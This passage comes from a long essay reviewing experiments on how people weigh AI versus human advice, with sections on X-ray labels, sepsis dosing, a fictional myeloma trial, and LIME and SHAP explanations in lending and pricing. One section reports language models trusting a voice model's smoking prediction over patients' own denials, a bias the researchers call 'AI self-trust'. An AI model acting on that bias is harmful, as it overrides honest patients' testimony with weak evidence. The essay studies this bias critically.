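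There may have been no accuracy gap between the two labels for explanations to close. When Gaube and colleagues analysed the two groups of physicians separately, accuracy was 4.2 points higher with the AI label among non-radiologists and 3.2 points higher among radiologists, but either difference could be due to chance.

(The calculation assumes that the regression takes Dr. Johnson's advice without arrows as its starting point, as the labels in the published table suggest. The group averages fit this. Radiologists were right 88.0 per cent of the time in that condition and 94.6 per cent of the time with the AI's name and arrows, which is an odds ratio of about 2.4. On the assumed reading the regression predicts 2.75. On the usual alternative, which measures each effect from a midpoint between the conditions, it predicts 4.83.)

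If the offset is real, the arrows probably produced it by letting physicians check the X-ray for themselves, not by improving their opinion of Dr. Johnson, since an arrow is no evidence about a radiologist's track record. A physician who can see whether the lung has collapsed at the marked spot hardly needs to trust whoever gave the advice. The caseworker in the fictional family's case can't use the "+0.09" beside the neighbour's report to check it, because she can't look through the window herself. A result about arrows on X-rays may therefore not carry over to feature attribution.

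The experiment also doesn't show whether arrows would help an AI that physicians distrust. The gap favoured the AI, so the arrows were making up for a relative lack of trust in a human. In addition, a senior radiologist drew the arrows, and software that marks regions of an image won't always do it as well.

The most serious limit is that the advice was always right. Gaube and colleagues cite earlier research in which case-by-case explanations made people rely more on advice even when it was incorrect. One of the X-rays in the 2021 study was difficult partly because overlapping ribs can look like a nodule in the lung. If incorrect advice had come with an arrow pointing at those ribs, it might well have persuaded physicians that there was a nodule, whether the advice was labelled as coming from an AI or a person. The difference between the two labels would then have disappeared because physicians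 were making the same mistake under both.

Arrows raised physicians' ratings of the advice by 0.25 points on the 7-point scale. Gaube and colleagues' abstract says that physicians rated the AI's advice higher than the human's, but the difference in their regression was 0.03 points (p = 0.771). The ratings therefore showed no gap between sources for an explanation to offset. Radiologists were 0.32 points more confident in their own diagnoses when the advice seemed to come from the AI. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have seen agreement from a machine as more valuable confirmation because they assumed it examines the image differently.

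### Aversion to algorithms and preference for them

Radiologists rated the AI's advice lower than the person's in the first experiment but not in the second. Gaube and colleagues think this may be because physicians in the first experiment also received some wrong advice. They compared the ratings of correct advice without arrows, the only condition the two experiments shared. The AI's average rating was 4.96 in the first experiment and 5.28 in the second, while Dr. Johnson's was 5.28 and then 5.26. The wrong advice seems to have lowered physicians' ratings of the AI but not of Dr. Johnson. However, the two experiments recruited different people two years apart, so something else may have changed.

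The explanation fits algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm's predictions that often persists when the algorithm outperforms people. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described it in 2015. According to *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), they found that people lose confidence in an AI system faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistakes.

Other researchers have found the reverse, which they call algorithm appreciation. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarises the best-known experiments. People relied more on advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it, whether they were making estimates about an image (202 participants), forecasting the popularity of songs (215) or predicting romantic attraction (286). Researchers had expected aversion in the romance experiment. The preference weakened in a further experiment, in which 403 people chose between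 the algorithm's estimate and their own rather than another adviser's. Experts also tended to disregard the algorithm. Both findings matter for the caseworker, an expert who mostly compares the risk score with her own impression of the family.

*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) reviews work showing that people accept AI more readily for calculation and prediction than for decisions in healthcare or criminal justice. A child welfare score is a prediction used for something close to a legal decision, so it's hard to say in advance how readily people will accept it. *Knowing About Knowing* cites a study in which the way experimenters described the two advisers changed how competent each seemed, and this in turn changed whether people showed aversion or appreciation. A study that compares "an algorithm" with "an expert" may therefore get a different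 result from one that compares "an expert system" with "another participant".

A label can also change behaviour when no one gives advice. Yasseri and colleagues describe an experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) that used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both cheat. Participants played against a person or a bot, and the experimenters sometimes lied about which. Bots were better than people at getting others to cooperate, but lost this advantage when participants knew they were bots.

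If people already prefer advice from an algorithm to advice from a person, an explanation that makes the algorithm more persuasive will widen the gap between the two. An experimenter therefore has to establish which source people prefer before calling any increase in their use of the AI's advice a correction of bias.

### Explanation as a remedy for aversion

The idea that explanations could overcome algorithm aversion comes largely from a study of jokes. In *Making sense of recommendations*, Yeomans, Shah and colleagues (2019) compared how well a computer and people predicted which jokes a person would find funny. The computer did better than strangers, friends and even family members, but people were still averse to relying on it. According to *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021), this was partly because they thought the way a person makes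 recommendations was easier to understand. If so, helping people understand the algorithm should reduce the aversion, and *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) credits Yeomans and colleagues with showing that it does. It also cites Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) for the related point that algorithms can lead to better outcomes and still put people off because they seem like black boxes.

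Bohlen and colleagues' own experiment was less encouraging. They asked 280 people to predict how many bicycles a hire scheme would rent out in a given hour, based on the weather, the time and the type of day, with a bonus of up to £5 for accuracy. All participants were told that a model's predictions had been wrong by 80 bicycles on average. Some also saw curves showing how each input raised or lowered the model's prediction. The model adds these effects together, so the curves showed exactly how it worked, unlike LIME's approximations.

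Before making any predictions, 180 of the participants chose between using the model and relying on themselves. Of those who had seen the curves, 63.9 per cent chose the model, compared with 60.2 per cent of those who hadn't. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.724), though with so few people the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 11 percentage points to a rise of about 18. Letting participants adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bicycles had a much clearer effect, raising the share who chose the model from 51.1 to 73.9 per cent.

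These people may have wanted control more than understanding. But the curves were a rather weak treatment. Participants saw them once, before they knew that they would have to choose, and the curves described the model in general rather than any single prediction. Bohlen and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone studied them. The experiment also had no human adviser. It tested whether an explanation makes people prefer a model to their own judgment, which bears only indirectly on whether an explanation closes the gap in how people treat AI and human advisers.

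In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors*, Ben David, Resheff and Tron (2021) had participants run a lemonade stand in an online game, for coins worth two US cents each. Each day, participants decided how many cups to make, then saw a recommendation and could switch to it. Some read that the recommendation came from a human expert, and others that it came from an algorithm. The algorithm's advice came with no explanation or with one of three short ones. All three mentioned several years of data from lemonade stands. The second also mentioned the player's own sales and market demand, and the third added that the algorithm was 90 per cent certain.

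The advice was perfect for several days. Then, on a day with a sunny forecast, the advice was to make ten cups, but nobody would buy any. Fewer players followed the advice after that, but the drop was substantially smaller among those whose explanations included their sales and market demand or the 90 per cent certainty.

People could reasonably forgive one failure after seeing the 90 per cent figure, since it implies that about one recommendation in ten will be wrong. The list of inputs gives no such reason, yet it also softened the drop, which suggests that part of the benefit came from the algorithm seeming well informed. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) mentions an earlier experiment that also suggests this. People moved further towards an AI's answer when it came with an explanation,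 and the explanation's quality made no difference.

Nagendran and colleagues had 86 intensive-care doctors prescribe fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors saw no advice for some patients, other doctors' prescribed doses for others, and an AI's recommendation for the rest, with or without an explanation showing which inputs had mattered most. Compared with no advice, the AI's recommendation changed the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres an hour without the explanation and 85 with it. For the blood-pressure drug, the average change was the same with and without the explanation. Seeing other doctors' prescriptions changed the fluid dose by 70 millilitres an hour, but this change was not statistically significant.

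The explanation therefore added nothing to the AI's influence. Some doctors said the inputs it displayed made no physiological sense. Doctors who rated the explanations useful didn't follow the explained advice any more closely than other doctors did, which is another reason to be wary of ratings. The comparison with colleagues is also hard to interpret, because the colleagues' doses were real prescriptions and differed from the AI's. A doctor might have moved her dose less towards her colleagues' because theirs was already close to what she would have prescribed.

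Neither the lemonade game nor the sepsis experiment included explanations for the human advice, so they can't show whether an explanation helps the algorithm in particular or would help any adviser. The X-ray figures show how much this could matter. If Gaube and colleagues had put arrows only on the AI's advice, they would have compared 85 per cent agreement with Dr. Johnson to 94 per cent with the AI, and concluded that arrows widened the gap from 7 points to 9. They put arrows on both, and the gap shrank to 1 point.

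Comparing an AI with a colleague who gives no explanation is also strange, because a doctor who doubts a colleague's recommended dose can ask about it. If people prefer human advice partly because they expect to be able to get an explanation, an experiment that doesn't let them ask removes some of what they value.

### Labels among people who use AI often

*Label Over Logic* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence, from January 2026, that source labels have not come to matter less as people get used to AI. The researchers showed 505 people in the United States comments on news articles and asked them to rate how logically accurate the reasoning was, from 1 to 5. Half of the 32 comments each person read contained a fallacy. One such comment argued that fear of snakes had saved many lives in Nepal, so people should stick to the tradition. Participants read that all the comments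 came from a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance or an AI with human assistance, or they read nothing about the source. In fact, people had written all of them with help from an AI.

| Label | Comments with a fallacy | Comments without one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.40 | 3.87 |
| AI | 2.53 | 3.81 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.88 |
| Human | 3.35 | 3.77 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.86 |

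The label made no difference to how people rated sound comments, but labels that put a human first raised ratings of fallacious comments by nearly a point. People who saw those labels also finished in 25 minutes instead of 28, so they may have read less carefully. Nahar and colleagues gave the same comments and labels to three language models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that the models' ratings of the logic did not differ reliably between labels.

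With only the "human" and "AI" labels, these results would have looked like algorithm aversion. The other conditions suggest that people were giving undeserved credit to human authors, since the AI label did no worse than no label at all. (The unlabelled condition may not be neutral, however. When Nahar and colleagues asked participants to rank the five kinds of source, 461 of them put undisclosed sources last.)

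An explanation that persuaded people to trust the AI's comments as much as the human's would close the gap, but people would then fall for the fallacies under both labels. It would be much better for an explanation to make people as critical of the human's reasoning as they already were of the AI's. Nobody has tested whether an explanation can do that with these comments, because Nahar and colleagues varied only the label.

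Familiarity with AI didn't prevent the effect. Of the 505 participants, 331 used AI tools at least a few times a week, and only 18 never did. Nahar and colleagues didn't report whether the label mattered less to frequent users, but it must have mattered to them at least somewhat. Across all participants, fallacious comments were rated 0.82 points higher on average under the human label than under the AI label. If that difference had come entirely from the third of participants who used AI less often, they would have had to rate these comments about 2.4 points higher under the human label. Starting from the AI label's average of 2.53, their average would be 4.9 out of 5, more than a point above the average for sound comments under any label.

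## Clinical trials, patient records and model predictions as rival evidence

In medicine, evidence is often labeled by research method instead of author, and doctors learn to rank studies by method. Randomized controlled trials, which assign treatments by chance, rank near the top. Observational studies, which compare patients whose doctors chose their treatments, rank lower. Medical prediction models are usually trained on the same kind of patient records that observational studies use, so a doctor who applied the ranking strictly would also put a model's prediction below a trial.

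Doctors say they value evidence from randomized trials more than observational evidence, but only slightly more when the subject is AI. Nagendran and colleagues asked the 86 intensive-care doctors in their sepsis experiment to rate, from 1 to 5, how important different kinds of evidence would be to their use of an AI system. Evidence from randomized trials averaged 3.33 and observational evidence 3.01.

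### Why trials rank above patient records

The ranking exists because doctors don't assign treatments at random. Suppose 200 people have the same cancer. Half are fit and half are frail, and 80 per cent of the fit patients will survive five years, compared with 40 per cent of the frail ones. Two drugs, red and blue, work equally well, but red has a reputation for being harsh, so doctors give it to 80 of the fit patients and only 20 of the frail ones. Of the 100 people on red, 64 + 8 = 72 survive. Of the 100 on blue, 16 + 32 = 48 survive. Red looks 24 percentage points better in the records only because more of the patients who took it were fit.

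In a trial, a coin toss would put about 50 fit and 50 frail patients on each drug, and about 60 patients in each group would survive. An analyst can get the same answer from the records if they show who was fit, by comparing fit patients only with other fit patients. She can't correct for things nobody wrote down, such as a doctor's hunch that someone wouldn't cope with the treatment. The coin toss balances those too, apart from chance differences.

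A doctor who knows nothing about two studies except their method should expect the trial to be closer to the truth. This prior is sound, and becomes a source bias only if she keeps it where the reason for it no longer applies, as it may not for a patient whom the trial would have turned away. Randomization makes the comparison fair among the people who enrolled, but it doesn't guarantee that the result holds for anyone else. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (Hussain, Lam and colleagues, 2024) cites registry data on multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, in which about 40 per cent of patients did not meet the entry criteria for the large trials that supported its treatments. Such trials tend to exclude people who are old, are in poor general condition or have failing kidneys.

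If red prolongs the lives of fit patients but its side effects cancel the benefit in frail ones, a flawless trial of fit patients will correctly find that it helps them. For a frail man, a study of records that include people like him may be better evidence, even though the drugs weren't assigned at random. The trial is still relevant, since red attacks the same cancer in his body. Competent doctors could disagree about how much weight to give it, but they should all rely on it less for him than for a patient who would have qualified. They should also rely less on a model if its records include nobody like him.

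### The myeloma experiment

Hussain and colleagues varied both. Between January and April 2023, they invited 284 physicians at two academic institutions to take part, and 32 did (11.3 per cent), all aged 40 or younger. Sixteen were residents in internal medicine, 13 were fellows training in blood diseases and cancer, and three were fully trained specialists.

Each physician treated 12 versions of the same 62-year-old man with newly diagnosed myeloma. The versions differed in how well he could look after himself, whether he had kidney or lung disease, and whether his cancer had high-risk genetic changes. The physicians chose between "treatment red" and "treatment blue", so their opinions about real drugs could not affect the choice. Both the trial and the model were fictional. Hussain and colleagues based the trial's survival curves loosely on those from a real trial, then shifted them up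 or down according to the man's characteristics to produce the model's curves.

Physicians saw the information in three tiers. The first was the trial's results, with a banner stating whether the man met the trial's entry criteria. In every case, the trial showed better survival with red and about equal side effects. The second tier added the model's predictions for that man, in the same kinds of chart. The third explained whether the model's training data included patients like him and how well it had predicted outcomes at other hospitals. At each tier, physicians chose a treatment and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. From the second tier on, they also rated the model's reliability. The last three columns show how many of the 32 physicians chose blue.

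| Case | Man qualifies for trial | Model trained on similar patients | What the model predicted | Trial only | Model added | Facts about model added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Same as trial | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B | Yes | Yes | Red better on survival, worse side effects | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| C | Yes | Yes | No survival benefit from red | 0 | 21 | 22 |
| D | Yes | Yes | No survival benefit from red, worse side effects | 0 | 28 | 29 |
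| E | No | Yes | Same as trial | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| F | No | Yes | Red better on survival, worse side effects | 7 | 17 | 18 |
| G | No | Yes | No survival benefit from red | 7 | 25 | 27 |
| H | No | Yes | No survival benefit from red, worse side effects | 6 | 29 | 31 |
| I | No | No | Same as trial | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| J | No | No | Red better on survival, blue has worse side effects | 11 | 4 | 10 |
| K | No | No | No survival benefit from red | 7 | 30 | 29 |
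| L | No | No | No survival benefit from red, blue has worse side effects | 11 | 5 | 14 |

In case C, 66 per cent of the physicians abandoned red as soon as the model contradicted the trial on survival. In case D, where the model also predicted worse side effects with red, 88 per cent did. At that point they knew nothing about how the model was built or tested. The trial was the kind of evidence ranked highest in medicine, and the man in both cases met its entry criteria.

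When the physicians had only the trial, they treated its rank as a sensible prior. They chose blue in 2 of 128 decisions about a man who qualified for the trial, with an average confidence of 7.2, and in 59 of 256 decisions about a man who didn't, with an average confidence of 6.0. (The man who didn't qualify was also sicker, which would make most doctors less sure.) Once the physicians saw the model's curves, whether the man qualified made little difference to their choices. Cases C and G have the same prediction, and 21 physicians chose blue in C, where the man qualified, and 25 in G, where he didn't. In D and H the numbers were 28 and 29. Physicians who put trials first would have chosen red much more often in C and D.

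Clinicians therefore do not always discount the newer source. If these physicians had a source bias, it seems to have favoured the model. Hussain and colleagues see a tendency towards automation bias, or uncritical deference to automated output. In C and D, most participants disregarded the trial, although one participant wrote that when the two sources disagreed, the model's data "was easy to throw out", which sounds like algorithm aversion.

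A physician who switched in case C may also have reasoned well. The man's cancer had high-risk genetic changes, and the trial reported an average over everyone enrolled, while the model made a prediction for him. "I'm assuming the model is taking something specific about the patient into account," one physician said in a later interview. Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that the screen encouraged this assumption by labelling the trial's results "Population Level" and the model's "Patient Level". Because the data were invented, nobody can say which treatment was better for him or whether the model deserved the trust it got.

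The experiment also cannot separate trust in the model from a reaction to what its charts showed. Hussain and colleagues describe these predictions as showing "no benefit with red". If the curves had shown a tie, the trial should have tipped the decision towards red, so either the curves put blue ahead or many physicians gave the trial no weight. The physicians also always saw the model's predictions after the trial, and people who are shown new charts and asked the same question again may suppose that the researchers expect a new answer. To measure the effect of the source itself, an experimenter would have to show all the physicians the same curves for this man but tell half of them that the curves came from a trial. Without that comparison, the evidence about source bias is indirect.

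The sample also limits the result. Twenty-nine of the 32 physicians were still in training, and physicians who agree to try a decision tool may like such tools more than their colleagues do. The participants rated their comfort with machine learning at only 2.2 out of 5. Their answers date from early 2023, and physicians have since had more than three years to form opinions of AI.

### Telling physicians about the model

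The third tier explained the source by saying whether the model had learned from people like this man, but not why it made its prediction for him. In case K, it hadn't learned from people like him. Before learning this, 72 per cent of the physicians had switched treatments because of the model's prediction, and 30 of the 32 were choosing blue. Afterwards, two went back to red and one moved to blue. Their confidence fell from 6.38 to 5.53, and their rating of the model's reliability fell from 5.59 to 4.75.

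In case G, the man was also outside the trial and the model made the same kind of prediction, but it had learned from similar patients. Its reliability rating rose from 5.66 to 6.53, and 27 physicians ended up choosing blue, compared with 29 in K. Physicians rated the model nearly two points more reliable in G than in K but followed it about equally often, so a researcher who collected only ratings would have concluded that the disclosure worked.

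It may have worked better in J and L, where the model predicted worse side effects with blue. In J, the number of physicians choosing blue fell from 11 to 4 when they saw the predictions, then rose back to 10 when they learned that the model had been trained on no similar patients, as one would expect if they had then disregarded the predictions. In L, nine physicians changed their choice at that point. Neither shift is statistically significant after correction for the number of tests Hussain and colleagues ran, but together they are a reason not to generalize from K alone.

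Six of the physicians also worked through case K aloud with a researcher present. Four of them returned to red when they heard about the training data, compared with two of the 32 in the main experiment. Hussain and colleagues suspect that being observed made the difference. If so, these physicians knew that a model is less reliable for patients it hasn't learned from, and were more likely to act on that knowledge when observed.

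The two physicians who stayed with blue mentioned the model's test results. "Even though the training dataset wasn't representative, it still performed well," one of them said. The text had reported a concordance index of 0.91, which is the share of patient pairs in which the model correctly predicts which patient will do better; guessing would score 0.5. The index was calculated separately for each treatment group, so it measures how well the model ranks patients who receive the same drug, not whether it can tell which drug is better. In the example of the 200 patients, a model based only on fitness would rank the patients on each drug fairly well but contain no information about the difference between red and blue. The disclosure combined a relevant warning with an impressive score that had little to do with the decision, and these two physicians gave the score more weight.

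For three of the cases, a fourth tier described a better test, in which the researchers said they had used the model to predict the trial's result from the records of patients who resembled its participants. This is the same idea as the archaeologists' check on a dating technique. In case E, physicians raised their rating of the model's reliability from 6.78 to 7.28 if the model had reproduced the trial's result, and lowered it to 5.06 if it had failed. Both changes were in the right direction, but the man in case E would not have qualified for the trial, so the model's success with people who did qualify is weaker evidence about him than it seems. Twenty of the 32 physicians could not correctly describe the procedure afterwards.

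### Published evidence instead of explanations of the model

In interviews, doctors express a preference that is hard to reconcile with these results. *Harnessing Biomedical Literature to Calibrate Clinicians' Trust in AI Decision Support Systems* (2023), by Qian Yang of Cornell University and colleagues, examines how clinicians check one another's suggestions, often by consulting scientific literature. Newswise's *AI tool gains doctors' trust by giving advice like a colleague* reports that the team interviewed nine doctors and three clinical librarians. Doctors who disagreed about a patient looked up research and considered each study's quality and relevance. Many wanted to know whether an AI tool had been through clinical trials, which such tools typically haven't. When the team put published studies beside an AI's advice, doctors preferred the studies to an explanation of how the AI worked.

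Other interview studies have reported similar views. *What Clinicians Want* (Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues, 2019) describes interviews with ten intensive-care and emergency clinicians in Toronto. All ten wanted to see that a model used clinically relevant features in line with evidence-based practice, and they regarded explanations as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. In *Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2024), five of the 11 Dutch clinicians interviewed asked, unprompted, about matters such as a model's training data and validation. Three said that they would automatically trust a device that had been tested and certified, as they trust laboratory equipment without knowing how it works. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026), the 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians,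 who had used a working system, wanted it to link its counter-intuitive findings to clinical guidelines.

Clinicians don't always ask for literature. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) follows a team that gave clinicians predictions with no explanation to find out what they would ask for. The clinicians wanted something they could compare with their own judgments, rather than the technical detail about the model that the developers had expected. The developers then considered marking the parts of a patient's video that carried the most risk, so that clinicians could watch those parts themselves.

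Like the arrows in the X-ray experiments, a published trial or a marked stretch of video lets a doctor judge the advice without first having to trust the model. Clinicians seem to get less use out of feature attribution. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, had 24 intensive-care clinicians treat four sepsis patients at moments chosen because the AI's recommendation differed from what clinicians had usually done. Adding feature attribution raised ratings of the AI's usefulness by 0.83 points on a 7-point scale but had no apparent effect on how often the clinicians agreed with the AI. Many of them followed one part of a recommendation while rejecting or delaying another.

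Explanations can also make clinicians more confident without making them more accurate, as Zhu and colleagues found with their system. A review of 45 studies, summarized in Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026), found that explanations can increase trust in AI but may lead clinicians to trust incorrect recommendations too much.

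The interviews don't show whether published evidence would do better. The physicians in the myeloma experiment had a randomized trial on the screen, and most of them still followed the model when it contradicted the trial on survival. They may have trusted the model's survival curves and side-effect charts because they looked like the ones in published trials. The results in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) partly fit this explanation. Seeing a better predicted outcome for one treatment could lead clinicians to choose it, although they often rejected predictions they couldn't rationalize. If physicians trust the format, they could trust a poor model as easily as a good one. An experimenter could test whether the format matters by showing some physicians the curves and others the same prediction in a sentence.

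Published evidence is also lacking where doctors most need help. There may be no trial to cite for a patient whom the trials would have excluded, and Hussain and colleagues think prediction models could fill this gap. A doctor who follows a model only when she has trial evidence will get the most support for patients for whom she already had good evidence.

### A patient's word against a measurement

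In the myeloma cases, whether the trial applied to the man depended on his own account. The physicians read either that he reported no symptoms and was completely independent at home, or that he reported leg pain and needed significant help. Doctors constantly rely on such reports, but measured data sometimes contradict them.

Anibal, Gunkel and colleagues (2024), in *The doctor will polygraph you now*, studied such a conflict over smoking. Other researchers had trained models to detect smokers among life-insurance applicants from recorded phone calls. Anibal and colleagues took voice recordings of 44 patients who had a voice or breathing disorder but no history of smoking, and selected the 17 whose voices were abnormal on most measures. They used a language model to generate three artificial variants of each, which protected the patients' privacy and gave 51 cases. They then gave language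 models the voice measurements and a statement that the patient had no history of smoking. The models had to answer "smoker" or "non-smoker" and indicate which evidence had influenced the answer more. A second version added the statement that a voice-analysis model had put the probability of smoking at 95 per cent.

Anibal and colleagues report a potential bias against what patients say, in favour of the measurements and the other AI's output. They call the preference for another AI's output "AI self-trust".

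The language models could have avoided this error, because the prompt included the voice model's track record. For English-speaking women, the voice model detected 68 per cent of smokers and classified 71 per cent of people correctly. If half of the people in that test smoked, it must have wrongly flagged about 26 per cent of the non-smokers. The likelihood ratio of a "smoker" prediction is then 0.68/0.26, or 2.6. If one in ten patients who deny smoking actually smokes, the prediction raises the probability that such a patient smokes from 10 per cent to about 23 per cent, far below 95 per cent. For men, it rises only to about 17 per cent. These figures are too high for the patients in question, because paralysed vocal cords or chronic cough can make a non-smoker's voice abnormal.

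This is direct evidence about language models but at best indirect evidence about clinicians. The test was also one-sided because none of the patients had smoked, so a system that always accepted the patient's account would have scored perfectly. A fair test would include patients who hide their smoking, as some real patients do.

An explanation could easily make things worse for an honest patient. Feature attribution for the voice model might show that jitter, a measure of small irregularities in pitch, contributed heavily to the prediction that he smokes. This would make the prediction look better supported without adding any evidence that he smokes. A note that his vocal-cord disease also causes jitter would be more useful, because it gives the clinician a reason to discount the measurement. Anibal and colleagues added medical histories to some of their prompts, but gave those prompts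 only to language models. Testing whether such a note helps would require showing it to only some clinicians, with both truthful and untruthful patients among the cases.

Much of what patients say never becomes an input to the model. A Dutch clinician in Röber and colleagues' study used the term "soft features" for patients' wishes and beliefs, which are missing from the data. A list of each input's contribution to the prediction therefore can't include them. A clinician who reads the list sees numbers beside the laboratory values but has to remember what the patient told her.

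Anibal and colleagues also object to the checking itself, however accurate it is. Asking for verification after a patient has answered a question implies that he has a poor memory or is lying, which is especially insulting when the subject is stigmatized, such as drug use. This concern overlaps with testimonial injustice, and a better explanation of the model's output would not remove it. Anibal and colleagues argue that anyone who wants to introduce such a system should have to show a substantial benefit to patients, and warn that people who feel disrespected may conceal more. Patients' reports would then become less reliable, and clinicians would have more reason to doubt them.

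## Prior beliefs about the information a model relies on

A caseworker may reject the line "neighbour's report: +0.09" because she thinks the neighbour made the story up, or because she believes him but thinks that one night alone matters little. Only her distrust of the neighbour can be a source bias, since the second reason is about relevance.

People weigh both relevance and reliability when they judge an algorithm's inputs. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača (2018) surveyed 576 people about software that predicts crime, and listed relevance and reliability separately among eight properties that affect whether people think using an input is fair. A review, *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), reports that, of the eight, relevance, reliability and whether the input causes the outcome mattered most.

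Feature attribution can give the caseworker a reason to change her mind about relevance. If a model predicts well and relies heavily on an input, then that input, or something correlated with it, probably helps predict the outcome. But she still learns nothing about the neighbour's honesty. So if people keep their beliefs about relevance after seeing an explanation, the same explanation is unlikely to correct their distrust of a source. Other effects of explanations may apply more directly to source bias. If an explanation does harm by drawing attention to a disputed input, the reason for the dispute may not matter much. None of the experiments below varied the source of an input, so their evidence on source bias is indirect.

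### Lending to strangers

*Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) reports one experiment with laypeople and another with property professionals. In the first, 607 people recruited online played an investment game for real money. An investor could keep 10 units or lend them to a stranger, ending up with 20 units if the stranger repaid and nothing otherwise. Lending therefore made sense whenever repayment was more likely than not. The borrowers were real people who had already decided, in an earlier study, whether to repay. Investors saw ten facts about each borrower: scores on five standard personality traits, competitiveness, patience, gender, and whether the person had older or younger siblings.

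Each participant made ten decisions alone, then 20 with an AI's prediction of whether the borrower would repay, then ten more alone about the same borrowers as the first ten. Of the participants, 306 saw only the prediction. The other 301 also saw a LIME explanation, in which green bars marked traits as evidence for repayment, red bars marked traits as evidence against it, and longer bars meant stronger evidence. According to the online appendix by Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, participants knew how accurate the model had been in tests and that it used only the ten facts on their screens. They didn't find out whether any borrower had repaid until the experiment was over.

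Bauer and colleagues worked out how much weight people gave each trait from their choices, using a regression that estimates how the chance of lending changed as the trait increased. They then compared how these weights changed in the two groups. The difference is the effect of the explanations over and above the predictions:

| Trait | What the bars showed | Change in weight with explanations on screen | Change in weight afterwards |
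|---|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness | Strong evidence against repayment | +240% | +149% |
| Patience | Strong evidence for repayment | +95% | +59% |
| Agreeableness | Almost no effect | −45% | Not significant |

People initially believed that competitive borrowers were a bad risk and patient ones a good risk, and the explanations strengthened both beliefs. They also initially relied on agreeableness more than on anything else. They relied on it much less while they could see the explanations, but went back to relying on it as before once the explanations were removed. Seeing the predictions alone did not permanently change how much weight people gave any factor.

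Bauer and colleagues see this as confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to information that agrees with what one already believes. The first experiment can't establish that, because the belief that the explanations contradicted was also about the feature with the shortest bars, and a long red bar is easier to remember than a very short one.

The explanations made people worse at the game. Both groups began by choosing correctly about 60 per cent of the time. The group that saw only the AI's predictions improved to 63.1 per cent, while the group that also saw explanations fell to 57.5 per cent. In the last ten rounds, when everybody was on their own again, the first group was correct 62.7 per cent of the time and the second 56.5 per cent.

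Much of the damage came from decisions about the most competitive borrowers. The model often predicted that these borrowers would repay, but a long red bar beneath the prediction showed that their competitiveness counted against them. People who saw the bar overruled these predictions 46.5 per cent of the time, compared with 21.2 per cent for people who saw only the prediction. Competitiveness was a poor reason to overrule the model, because the most competitive borrowers repaid 77.4 per cent of the time and the others 79.8 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the final rounds, people who had seen explanations lent to only 44.7 per cent of the most competitive borrowers, ten percentage points fewer than people who had seen only the predictions.

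(These repayment rates also mean that somebody who ignored the traits and the AI and lent every time would have been right nearly 80 per cent of the time. The AI was right about 69 per cent of the time. It was better than the participants, but they were not rejecting the advice of an oracle.)

### Pricing apartments

For the second experiment, Bauer and colleagues recruited 153 people from the German property industry, with an average of 13.8 years' experience in it. Participants estimated the asking price per square metre of apartments that differed in only three respects: the city (Frankfurt or Cologne), whether there was a balcony, and the district's share of Green voters (low, average or high).

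This time Bauer and colleagues measured beliefs directly, by having the experts use sliders to enter how many euros each feature added to or took off an apartment's price. The experts then priced eight more apartments. One group had no help, another saw an AI's predicted price, and a third saw the predicted price with each feature's SHAP contribution in euros. Afterward, all the experts set the sliders again. Those without help changed their figures by an average of €166, those who saw only predictions by €165, and those who saw explanations by €299.

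Experience therefore didn't make people immune to explanations. To test for confirmation bias, Bauer and colleagues counted an explanation as confirming an expert's belief if both had the same sign, for instance if both said that a balcony raises the price. About half of the explanations did. The regression estimates how much higher an expert's final figure was for every extra €100 in the explanation:

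| Expert's confidence in the earlier belief | Explanation contradicted it | Explanation confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| All | €30 | €47 |
| Low | €34 | €45 |
| High | €15 | €45 |

Confident and unconfident experts absorbed confirming explanations equally, but the confident ones took little from explanations that contradicted them. Bauer and colleagues conclude that unconfident experts showed no confirmation bias, which is a little too strong. The €11 gap between the unconfident experts' responses to the two kinds of explanation (€34 and €45) could be due to chance, but so could the difference between that gap and the confident experts' gap of €30.

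Bauer and colleagues also argue that a rational person would give an explanation the same weight whether or not it fitted her beliefs. That is true if she already knows how reliable the model is, but if she doesn't, an improbable claim should lower her trust in its source, by the Bayesian reasoning set out earlier. An agent who has sold flats with balconies for 14 years, and reads that a balcony lowers the price, has some reason to think the software is faulty. That reason is stronger the more sure she is and the better her grounds, which matches the pattern in the table. The experts received no feedback that could have shown them whether the model or their own beliefs were wrong. The asymmetry may therefore be confirmation bias or reasonable doubt about an unfamiliar source.

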